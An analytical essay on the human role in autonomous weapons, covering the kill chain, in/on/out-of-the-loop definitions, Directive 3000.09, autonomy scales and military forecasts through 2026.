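# Oversight Only or Setting the Mission: Reduced Human Roles in Autonomous Warfare

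## The decision to attack and the places a person can hold in it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The US Navy first put the Phalanx, a gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, on a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case for banning fully autonomous weapons. The Phalanx does one narrow job close to its ship. Newer weapons can look for targets on open ground, far from the people who launched them, which raises the question of what part a person still has in an attack.

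Two reduced human roles come up often. In one, the machine starts attacks while a person watches and can stop it. In the other, a person sets the goal and limits beforehand, and the weapon then acts without anyone deciding on individual attacks. Some planners and critics expect military autonomy to settle on one of these two arrangements. Dividing an attack into its parts helps show what each role leaves to a person.

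### The steps of an attack

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber did not change course to strike until 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses this strike to introduce the "kill chain", the US military's sequence for attacking targets that turn up during operations: find, fix (identify), track, target (decide whether to attack), engage (strike) and assess the result.

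The Department of Defense (2018) sets out the steps of an attack in its joint targeting doctrine. Sensors first detect something that might be a target, and staff either keep examining it, send it on for attack, or drop it, possibly adding it to a list of things that forces must not strike. Staff then confirm its identity and exact position and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. If the sensors lose track of it, staff identify it again. In the next step, which the doctrine confusingly calls "target", operations staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, and choose a weapon, and somebody with the authority approves the engagement. An order goes out to a crew only after this approval, and the crew must receive and understand it. Afterwards someone judges whether the strike worked and whether to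 repeat it.

Even earlier, a commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritized list of targets, and planners assign forces to them. The commander also states how much risk is acceptable, so that people on the scene can act quickly without asking. For a target already on the list, people in the later steps mostly confirm decisions that others have made.

The decision to attack consists of at least four decisions: whether this kind of target is worth attacking, whether a particular object is that kind of target, whether the law and acceptable risk allow an attack now, and whether to fire the weapon. Different people make these decisions, some days before impact and others seconds before. An assurance that "a human makes the decision" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which decision.

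The 2018 doctrine also allows for compression. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform all six steps by itself, with a much shorter round of coordination and approval. An autonomous weapon takes this further by moving steps from the crew into software. (The 2018 edition is the latest one open to the public; the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision in April 2026, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.)

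### The critical functions

The debate about autonomous weapons concerns two parts of this chain, selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a meeting with representatives of 20 states, calls these the "critical functions". Selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing. Attacking covers any use of force against the target, whether it neutralises, damages or destroys it. A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, however simple or sophisticated its software, because the same legal questions arise about whether it can comply with the law of war in the intended circumstances and whether anyone can be held accountable when it does not.

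Some participants at the meeting thought this was too broad a basis for regulation because it covers existing weapons that states regard as legal. One speaker agreed that the critical functions matter but argued that human involvement in the rest of the targeting process also affects whether a weapon is lawful. This argument applies directly to people who only set parameters, because they do nearly all of their work before the critical functions begin.

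### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from control engineering, where the "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch defined three positions a person can hold in relation to this loop, and much later writing repeats its definitions. With a person in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the weapon does both itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon does both with no human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a nominal supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

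The United States uses other words. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and now under a review that the White House ordered in 2026, has three categories:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one that its makers and users intend to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
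- An *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets after activation with no further intervention by an operator.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates these with in, on and out of the loop. The match is good enough for most purposes but inexact, because the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers the supervised kind, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. A count of "autonomous weapons" in the American sense therefore includes weapons with a person on the loop.

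The lower boundary is even looser. Human Rights Watch counts a human as in the loop when the weapon can use force only on a human command. Under the Department of Defense's definition, the operator must select the target, but the weapon may then find it, track it and time the shot. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on what an operator can select at once. A weapon sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because the formation is a "specific target group", while a weapon sent against a particular model of tank is autonomous because a model is only a type of target.

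Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

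Critics would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that people disagree about where to place someone who gives only the initial order.

### One munition, three arrangements

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy arguably did this to radar transmitters in the early 1990s. Suppose an army launches one to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence vehicles in a valley before its own aircraft fly through. The airframe, camera and software stay the same in what follows.

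When a person must approve each strike, the munition finds a vehicle that matches its target profile and radios the picture to an operator. The operator looks at the vehicle and its surroundings, then approves or refuses the strike. Without approval, the munition keeps circling. After approval, it may steer itself through the final dive, and the American directive would still class it as semi-autonomous because a person selected this vehicle.

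If the operator only watches, the same picture appears on the screen, but the munition has already begun its attack and will complete it unless the operator presses abort. The change in software may be tiny, but it greatly changes the effect of doing nothing. If the operator is distracted, undecided or looking at another screen, the strike now goes ahead, whereas under the first arrangement it would not have.

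In the third arrangement, nobody looks at a picture of the target. Before launch, an officer enters a vehicle type, an area on the map and a two-hour period, and may also mark a strip around a village where the munition may not strike. The munition then attacks the first vehicle that meets these criteria. Because the officer chose a type rather than a particular vehicle or formation, the directive classes this as an autonomous weapon, even though a person decided quite a lot. The directive requires such weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else to break off or obtain further operator input.

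A person's role in an attack can easily change, and a description of the drone's hardware alone may not show what that role is. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones with an "operator on the loop", and they can reportedly carry out the whole mission themselves. But an operator still made the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security.

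### The two reduced roles

In the *oversight-only role*, a person monitors and can stop attacks that the weapon itself starts, but does not select the targets or approve the strikes. The person's veto must be able to take effect before impact, because otherwise they can only watch.

A person in the *mission-parameter role* sets the goal, the permitted targets, the area, the duration and any other limits before the weapon starts. Everyone who launches a weapon sets some of these things, but in this role neither that person nor anyone else later decides on individual attacks.

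| | Approval of each strike | Oversight only | Mission parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop term | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Category in Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| When the person acts | After the munition finds a vehicle and before it attacks | During the attack | Before launch |
| What the person knows then | This vehicle and its surroundings, as the sensors show them | The same, but only for the time left before impact | The type of target, and the area as last reported |
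| What the person can still change | Whether the attack begins | Whether the attack continues | Everything before launch, nothing after it |
| What happens if the person does nothing | No strike | The strike goes ahead | No launch; after launch, strikes go ahead |

The two reduced roles have different strengths and weaknesses. The officer who sets parameters can have maps, legal advice and an hour to think, but cannot know that a bus will stop beside the vehicle at 3:40. The overseer may see the bus, but may have only seconds to act and must rely on what the munition's camera shows. If the box on the map was badly drawn, the overseer can do little beyond aborting one attack after another.

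An army can use both roles at once, and some already do. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), a land version of the Phalanx that protects bases, is the best-documented case. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says the human part is "mainly in the initial programming", with only a veto during operation. A speaker at the International Committee of the Red Cross meeting concluded that the commander of the same weapon retains the decision to attack, since the commander chooses when to switch it on, oversees it and can switch it off. The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts but differ on whether switching a weapon on counts as deciding to attack what it later shoots at. Much of the wider dispute about the mission-parameter role concerns the same question.

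When people hold both roles, oversight can also fail in mid-flight. It needs a working radio link, which enemies can jam, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. If the overseer's link to the munition over the valley drops, the munition either breaks off or carries on, depending on what somebody chose before launch. If it carries on, the overseer can no longer stop it, and the only human decisions still in force are the ones about type, area and time. The oversight-only role has then become the mission-parameter role without anyone deciding that it should. An army that expects jamming and lets its weapons continue would therefore have to set the parameters as carefully as if there were no overseer.

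When a weapon loses its link to the operator, the human role depends on what the operator had already chosen. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after losing the connection, but a person had selected that target. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous, can reportedly select and engage targets itself where radio control is impossible. According to Just Security, the Turkish Kargu-2's use in Libya without a data connection to an operator led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, a description the manufacturer disputes.

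### What it means to call a role an end state

An end state is a lasting division of work between people and machines. Saying that one of the reduced roles is the end state is a much stronger claim than saying that armies sometimes use it. An expert at the Red Cross meeting, discussing whether C-RAM leaves enough time for human intervention, noted that the system operates only for limited periods. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun tested on the border with the North, needed a human command to fire but reportedly also had an automatic mode. Both weapons show that people will hand over the critical functions for a few minutes under attack, or keep the option of doing so. To be an end state, the reduced role would have to be the normal arrangement across many kinds of mission, with no expectation that people will later return to approving each strike.

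Official documents do contain statements of that larger kind. An American roadmap for ground robots, quoted by Human Rights Watch, named "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and "full autonomy" as the ultimate one, which makes oversight an intermediate stage. According to Bloomberg News, the unpublished targeting doctrine of 2026 envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch had described much the same course in 2012, with people keeping "a limited oversight role" or none, and wanted governments to prevent it. Neither the plans nor the warning should be read as a forecast, because governments can cancel plans and people issue warnings in the hope of preventing what they describe.

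## Forecasts and doctrines that leave people only oversight or goal-setting

People have predicted reduced human roles in warfare for at least 25 years, in journals, service plans and doctrine. They do not all predict the same role, and some want the change while others fear it.

### Forecasts in which people only set goals

In an early forecast, Thomas Adams (2001) predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. His article, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, appeared in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. In mid-2000, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already added $246.3 million to a defence bill to speed up the development of unmanned weapons.

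If Adams is right, a veto will not help much either, because a person who is too slow to direct a weapon is also too slow to stop it, and nobody can watch thousands of weapons at once. People would then have only the mission-parameter role, in which they make decisions before the fighting starts.

John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, predicted "hyperwar" in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). In this kind of conflict, people would be almost absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which American officers call the OODA loop, after a model by Colonel John Boyd. People would provide "broad, high-level inputs", and machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of decisions along the way.

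The commander's role in hyperwar is an extreme version of setting mission parameters. An officer who gives a loitering munition a vehicle type, an area and a two-hour limit has at least decided what it may attack, while a commander in hyperwar may have decided little beyond what the attack should achieve.

Allen and Husain also recommended that the United States invest so that it could wage hyperwar and no enemy could surprise it by doing so first. Both had a financial interest in this, since Husain ran SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board, as their author notes disclose. That doesn't make them wrong, but their main illustration is a pair of invented scenes.

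In the scene dated January 2018, a cyberattack blinds an American destroyer, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples it, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In the scene dated 28 May 2027, software defeats the cyberattack within microseconds. The captain, wearing an augmented-reality headset, then releases a battery of autonomous drones with a sweep of his hand. Some of his crew die but the ship survives, and he reflects that nearly every step requiring a human decision had endangered it.

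The 2027 scene supports a much narrower claim than the one Allen and Husain make. The captain knows that an attack is under way and switches on a defence against incoming weapons, which is roughly what the commander of a ship with a Phalanx can already do. The scene is no evidence that machines could plan an offensive, or choose targets in a town, from a few broad inputs. Husain still made the broader claim in a later article, describing hyperwar as "eventually minimizing human control over most decisions".

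### Forecasts and plans that keep a person on the loop

Eight years earlier, the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) had described a milder change. The plan covered the purchase, staffing and use of drones over four decades. It predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring "the execution of certain decisions", and that one pilot would direct a swarm of aircraft.

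This is the oversight-only role, and the planners both predicted it and set out steps towards it. They thought that by 2047 computers could complete the whole OODA loop in micro- or nanoseconds. They also wanted people to be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy at any moment. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because nobody can veto a decision that takes a nanosecond, and a person can at most stop the actions that follow from it.

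The planners said that before machines could make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to settle whether to allow this at all, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would be responsible for mistakes. If the leaders agreed, commanders would adjust the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Once these limits were set, a person would keep a veto.

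It is unclear whether the Air Force saw this as the end state. The planners scheduled a "Path Toward Full Autonomy" for fiscal years 2025 to 2047, which suggests that oversight was an intermediate stage. They also knew that oversight depends on communications, and conceded that no system can guarantee that messages get through. They wanted to develop crewed and unmanned aircraft together, in case an enemy cut the data links or leaders lacked the political will for autonomous strikes.

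The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan in less than five years. When the service later published a plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker used "on the loop" in a much narrower sense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, he wanted one pilot to be on the loop for a whole fleet of drones that could largely fly themselves, but a human would still make the decisions about airstrikes. An officer who talks about moving people "on the loop" may therefore not mean that machines should start attacks.

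Some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have forecast a similar change. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Kania (2017) reported that they expected AI to speed up combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace, a point they called a "singularity" on the battlefield. Commanders would keep ultimate authority "on the loop" without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people remained as planners, administrators and commanders. This forecast combines both reduced roles, since planners set goals beforehand and a commander on the loop can still intervene.

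Kania doubted that the PLA had any consensus on taking people out of the loop, and she thought it unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Its senior commanders tend to distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct individual units. They might welcome machines as an alternative to subordinates they distrust, or they might be just as reluctant to delegate to software. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. Still, Kania concluded that the PLA might be less averse to taking people out of the loop if doing so gave it an advantage.

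Chinese and American writers made similar forecasts, but they did not reach them independently. PLA researchers had followed American defence plans closely, and Kania found that they seemed to have taken their concepts for combining people and machines mainly from US writings. They were also heavily influenced by the AI program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a leading Go player. Some PLA strategists took this as proof that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions, although in Go, unlike in war, both players can see the whole board. The predictions were also often vague. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of 52 Chinese articles published between 2017 and 2020, found that most of the writers did not explicitly define the kind of warfare they were describing.

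### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

A forecast in official doctrine matters more than one in a journal, because officers across all the services work from doctrine. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. Outsiders know the chapter only from the passages that Bloomberg News quoted.

The chapter looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If "actions" means attacks, this is the oversight-only role. But the word might cover only smaller steps in targeting, such as sending a drone to take another look at a building or putting the building on a list for a person to approve.

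Another passage goes further, forecasting that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems, which might leave people only the role of setting mission parameters. This is a conditional forecast, with no order to buy or use anything. Bloomberg nevertheless called the document the most explicit sign so far of a Pentagon focus on removing people from life-and-death decisions.

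The doctrine also cautions that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. It tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past difficulties with automated targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tools they use. A commander can bear all of these responsibilities without approving each strike.

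Militaries could also use more AI without reducing the human role. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts hoped AI could catch mistakes, for example by automatically checking a target against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. The question had become urgent after a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Such a check would give the person who approves a strike more information.

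When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future. The official did not say which decisions count as critical. The American Phalanx selects and engages targets by itself, so the official presumably did not count older automation of that kind as AI.

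The doctrine and the official's statement commit the United States to very little. The passages Bloomberg quoted from the doctrine do not oblige the military to field weapons that start attacks themselves. The official's assurance does not forbid such weapons, and another official could change it at any time. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard does not prescribe a fixed human role or require human approval of each attack. The doctrine does, however, present both reduced roles as possible futures for which officers should prepare.

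### Warnings and conditions from inside the military

In the same month, Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, treated this development as a danger. Their essay *Losing the Loop*, which gives their own views and not the government's, describes it in stages. At first, AI sorts data and makes recommendations, and a person visibly decides. As the software does more of the filtering and ranking, the decision-maker becomes a supervisor, who still has the authority but has less time to think and sees the options as the machine has arranged them. With even more autonomy, human influence moves "upstream" into design, programming and authorisation.

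In their account, oversight is therefore only a stage, and it leads to a role close to setting mission parameters. They worry that responsibility will spread across designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say clearly who caused an outcome. They also fear that commanders will judge a strike by data from the same systems that informed the decision to strike. If those data are wrong, the operation can look precise and successful while the damage on the ground goes unnoticed.

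The mechanism is plausible, but Annett and Giordano offer little evidence for it. They call the effects on human judgement "measurable" but give no measurements. They also overstate the existing safeguard when they write that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. This is true only if designing, authorising or launching a weapon counts as involvement, because the directive includes a category of weapons that need no further intervention once activated.

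Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, was more open to the change. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told a special forces conference in Florida that he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, but that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". This condition could apply to either reduced role. A commander might gain that confidence by testing a weapon and limiting where it can strike, or by having someone watch it with the power to veto. Bradley did not specify which he had in mind in the remarks AP quoted.

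### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. He assigned a team called Project Agincourt to set it up. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and planned to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

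Accounts differ on whether creating the command requires legislation. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise a new combatant command. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require legislation.

The command's approved mission is to work with the services and industry to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The wording that Vincent quotes does not cover who selects targets or approves attacks. The word "autonomous" does not settle this either. Guidance from the Army's acting secretary lists "autonomous fires" among the systems that should enter service sooner, alongside boats that carry supplies and machines that breach obstacles. A supply boat can steer itself without attacking anyone, but an "autonomous" rocket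 launcher might drive itself to a firing position and wait for an order, or it might find and attack targets itself.

A new command for autonomous systems therefore could influence the human role but does not determine it. Project Agincourt's leaders are already directing the services on career fields for robotics, and a separate headquarters could eventually help decide how many weapons one operator has to supervise. If that number were high enough, the operator could not in practice veto each attack, even with the formal authority to do so.

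### The older forecasts and the weapons of 2025 and 2026

It was easy to predict in 2001 that some weapons would attack without a person's approval, because the Phalanx had already been at sea for two decades. The bolder prediction was that this arrangement would spread from a few defensive systems to most of warfare. Public information about weapons in use in 2025 and 2026 does not show that this has happened.

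Drones have become small, cheap and numerous, much as Adams expected, but people still select the targets for many of them. Russia's V2U may be closer to the forecasts, but reports of its autonomy come largely from Ukrainian intelligence, and outsiders cannot easily check how often the drone attacks without an operator.

The best-known uses of AI in recent wars look more like the early stages in Annett and Giordano's account, in which software shapes what people see before they decide, than like hyperwar. AP reported that American technology companies had helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, and Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had commercial AI tools available for its operations in Iran. Neither report described AI that started attacks by itself.

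There is even less evidence from China. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), Jacob Stokes said that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a September 2025 parade where the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to accompany piloted aircraft. But a parade cannot show how well the software works or who would decide when these machines fire.

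It is arguably too early to judge the forecasts. The Air Force gave its path to full autonomy until 2047. Allen and Husain set their successful sea battle in May 2027, about four months before the new command is supposed to begin operating. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) still placed the battlefield singularity in the future. The public record may also understate how far the change has gone, because armies have good reasons to keep secret whether an operator approves attacks or can only veto them.

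## Autonomy scales and what their top levels leave to people

Phrases such as "full autonomy" imply that autonomy has a scale and that armies are moving towards the top of it. Engineers drew up the best-known scale in the 1970s to describe how a person and a computer share a task. At its top four levels, the person has no say in the action, and the levels differ only in how much the person is told about what the computer has done.

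### The ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published their scale in 1978, in a study of undersea machines that people control from a distance. Later writers often use the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
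2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts by itself and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts by itself and informs the person only if asked.
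9. The computer acts by itself and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts by itself, ignoring the person.

At level 5, the loitering munition over the valley attacks a vehicle only after the operator approves. At level 6, it shows the operator the vehicle, waits a few seconds and attacks unless the operator objects. At level 7, it attacks and then sends back a picture of the wreck. At level 8, it sends the picture only if someone asks, and at level 9, the software decides whether to send one. At level 10, the officer who launched the munition may never learn what it hit.

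The strikes at levels 7 to 10 are all the same to the crew of the vehicle, but the differences between the levels matter for what the officer does next. If a report comes back that the munition has hit a bus, the officer can hold back a second munition still on the ground.

The oversight-only role roughly fits level 6. At that level, a person can veto an action before the computer takes it, but the person watching the munition may also be able to abort a dive that has already begun. The scale has no separate level for stopping an action already under way.

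The scale has no clear place for the mission-parameter role, because it describes how a person and a computer interact during a task, and this role ends before the task begins. Once the munition is flying, it operates somewhere between levels 7 and 10, depending on what it reports. It gets the same rating whether an officer spent an hour on the boundaries, marked off the village and set a two-hour limit, or launched it against any vehicle in the province.

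One could treat the planning as a separate task. If software proposes a search area and the officer approves it, the planning is at level 5, while the strike may be at level 10. The mission would then have two levels, and quoting only the strike's level would leave out everything the officer did.

### Rating four functions separately

A single scale also can't show that a computer does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. To address this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the job into four functions and rated each separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Approval and veto make little sense for a camera search, so "high" and "low" are enough for some of the munition's ratings.

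| Function | Approval of each strike | Oversight only | Mission parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the munition searches the valley by itself | High | High |
| Analysing it | High: the software compares vehicles with the target profile | High | High |
| Selecting the action | Level 5: the operator must approve | Level 6: the operator can veto | Levels 7 to 10, within the limits set before launch |
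| Carrying it out | High: the munition steers its own dive | High, unless the operator aborts | High |

Rated with a single number, the munition whose operator approves each strike would be at level 5, which sounds like an even split, although the software does almost everything except give the approval. Averaging the four functions would also mislead, because all three arrangements would score similarly even though they leave people very different powers.

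The separate ratings still depend on the rater. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) applied the model to THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. They rated its automation relatively high on the first three functions and low on the last, because a person controls whether the selected action goes ahead. By their method, the operator who approves the munition's strikes might belong in the bottom row of the table instead of the one above it.

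Which function the software takes over matters in practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy target and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software only listed possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the units. Other versions ranked all the pairings, showed the top three, or recommended the best one. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Incorrect recommendations sharply reduced accuracy, whichever form they took, but the plain list did not.

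The three kinds of recommendation correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4, at which the person formally decides everything. So a low level of automation does not guarantee that the person decides independently. The effect was stronger when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, presumably because people had more reason to trust it. No participant was limited to a veto, so the simulation does not show how people perform at level 6.

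For decisions involving lethal force, the three researchers recommended a moderate level of automation, with a person making the final decision, unless designers could guarantee complete reliability. They thought designers rarely could. Parasuraman, who had co-written the best-known version of the scale, clearly did not regard its top level as the goal for weapons.

The same article predicted, less convincingly, that people would always keep some oversight of lethal systems in combat and the ability to override them, so automation would rarely reach the highest level except for simple control functions. But by 2007, weapons that nobody can override, such as naval mines, had been in use for generations.

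### Why the levels are not a ladder

A weapon can rank high on the ten levels without being technically advanced. A contact mine, one of the simplest weapons at sea, explodes when a hull touches it, and nobody approves the explosion or has time to prevent it. If exploding on contact counts as a decision, the mine belongs at or near level 10.

A remotely piloted aircraft is far more complicated, with its cameras, satellite link and ground stations. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by such aircraft, according to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which independently advises the US defence secretary. Yet the aircraft fires only when a person commands it to. On the same flight it may follow waypoints by itself, so its navigation can be at a high level of autonomy while its weapons stay at a low one.

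The scale measures how much of the work people have handed over, however easy or hard that work is. Even a crude weapon can reach the top level if its engineer leaves out the radio. Better technology matters because it widens the range of tasks that people might reasonably hand over.

The more advanced weapon can still end up with more supervision. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, suggests as a rule of thumb in a War on the Rocks article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (Horowitz, 2025), that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without making people less accountable. Software that recognises enemy ships or aircraft is therefore more promising than software that has to judge whether a person is a combatant. Horowitz expects that an autonomous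 tank would probably need a good deal of human oversight because it would be among the hardest weapons to build and test.

Weapons that can operate at a high level of autonomy are not always used that way. Horowitz writes that the Phalanx is normally under direct human control, and that its operator switches it to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person could track and engage. Operators of Anduril's Altius have reportedly kept the final decision on each target as well.

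None of this proves that military autonomy will stop short of the top level. Speed, jamming or sheer numbers may give armies a reason to reach that level and stay there. But that reason has to come from the conditions of war, because a scale doesn't cause weapons to move up it.

### The Defense Science Board's advice against levels

The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon in 2012 to stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of them and concluded that they gave designers little help and were even counterproductive.

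In the board's view, military planners had misread Sheridan's scale, which he had offered as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at any given moment of a mission. They had turned it into a development roadmap, on which a vehicle operates at one level throughout and each level is harder to build than the one below. Missions consist of many functions that run at the same time or one after another, and people and computers may share each function differently, so a drone can be at several levels at once.

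The board blamed these roadmaps for bad designs. Programmes focused more on giving the computer particular functions than on what the computer and its operator could achieve together. The resulting systems were "brittle", meaning they worked in expected conditions but failed in others, and the services had to add people to fill the gaps. This explanation is plausible, but the board based it on what its members had seen and heard, and did not compare programmes that used levels with those that did not.

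As a replacement, the board proposed that designers look at three things:

- who needs each function, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the whole mission;
- when they need it, since the best division of work may change between the start, middle and end of a mission;
- what the system loses in exchange, for instance when software that follows a plan efficiently fails to notice that the plan no longer fits.

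Unlike the ten levels, this framework has a place for the role of setting mission parameters. The board puts "specifying permissible delegation of authority and bounds on actions" in the opening phase of a mission, as planning that software could support. The description of the system then includes the officer who draws the box on the map, along with that officer's rank and when they act. The third item also covers a danger of the role, which is that a munition may keep to its parameters after the situation that justified them has changed.

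The board thought the Pentagon used too little autonomy, and complained that levels fed fears of "unbounded autonomy". It assured commanders that people supervise all systems to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. That is true only if supervision includes the limits that someone wrote into the software beforehand. A sergeant can usually send a runner after a soldier to call off an attack, but nobody can do that with a munition that has lost its radio link.

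Later in 2012 the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which sorted weapons into categories by the operator's role. The board had been advising people who design and buy machines, while the directive had to specify which weapons needed extra review by senior officials, so it needed a dividing line.

### The dispute over "the loop"

The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop reduce the scale to three positions, and critics have made similar complaints about them. For example, a pilot firing the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, selects a radar track and releases the missile, which then calculates its own course to the target. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out that the pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the choice of course.

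Senior officers can be just as unclear. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to DiNapoli, who quotes the testimony, he added that this would identify the key areas where people must still make the decisions. People who make those decisions would be in the loop under the usual definition.

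DiNapoli argues that modern AI makes this problem worse. His first example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who monitors it is on the loop if the loop covers only speed and distance, but in the loop if it also covers steering and the choice to switch the system on. A pilot is supposed to direct the Air Force's planned drone "wingmen" by calling plays, as in American football. If a drone leaves its assigned play to deal with a threat to the pilot's aircraft, it is similarly unclear which decision should determine whether the pilot is in or on the loop.

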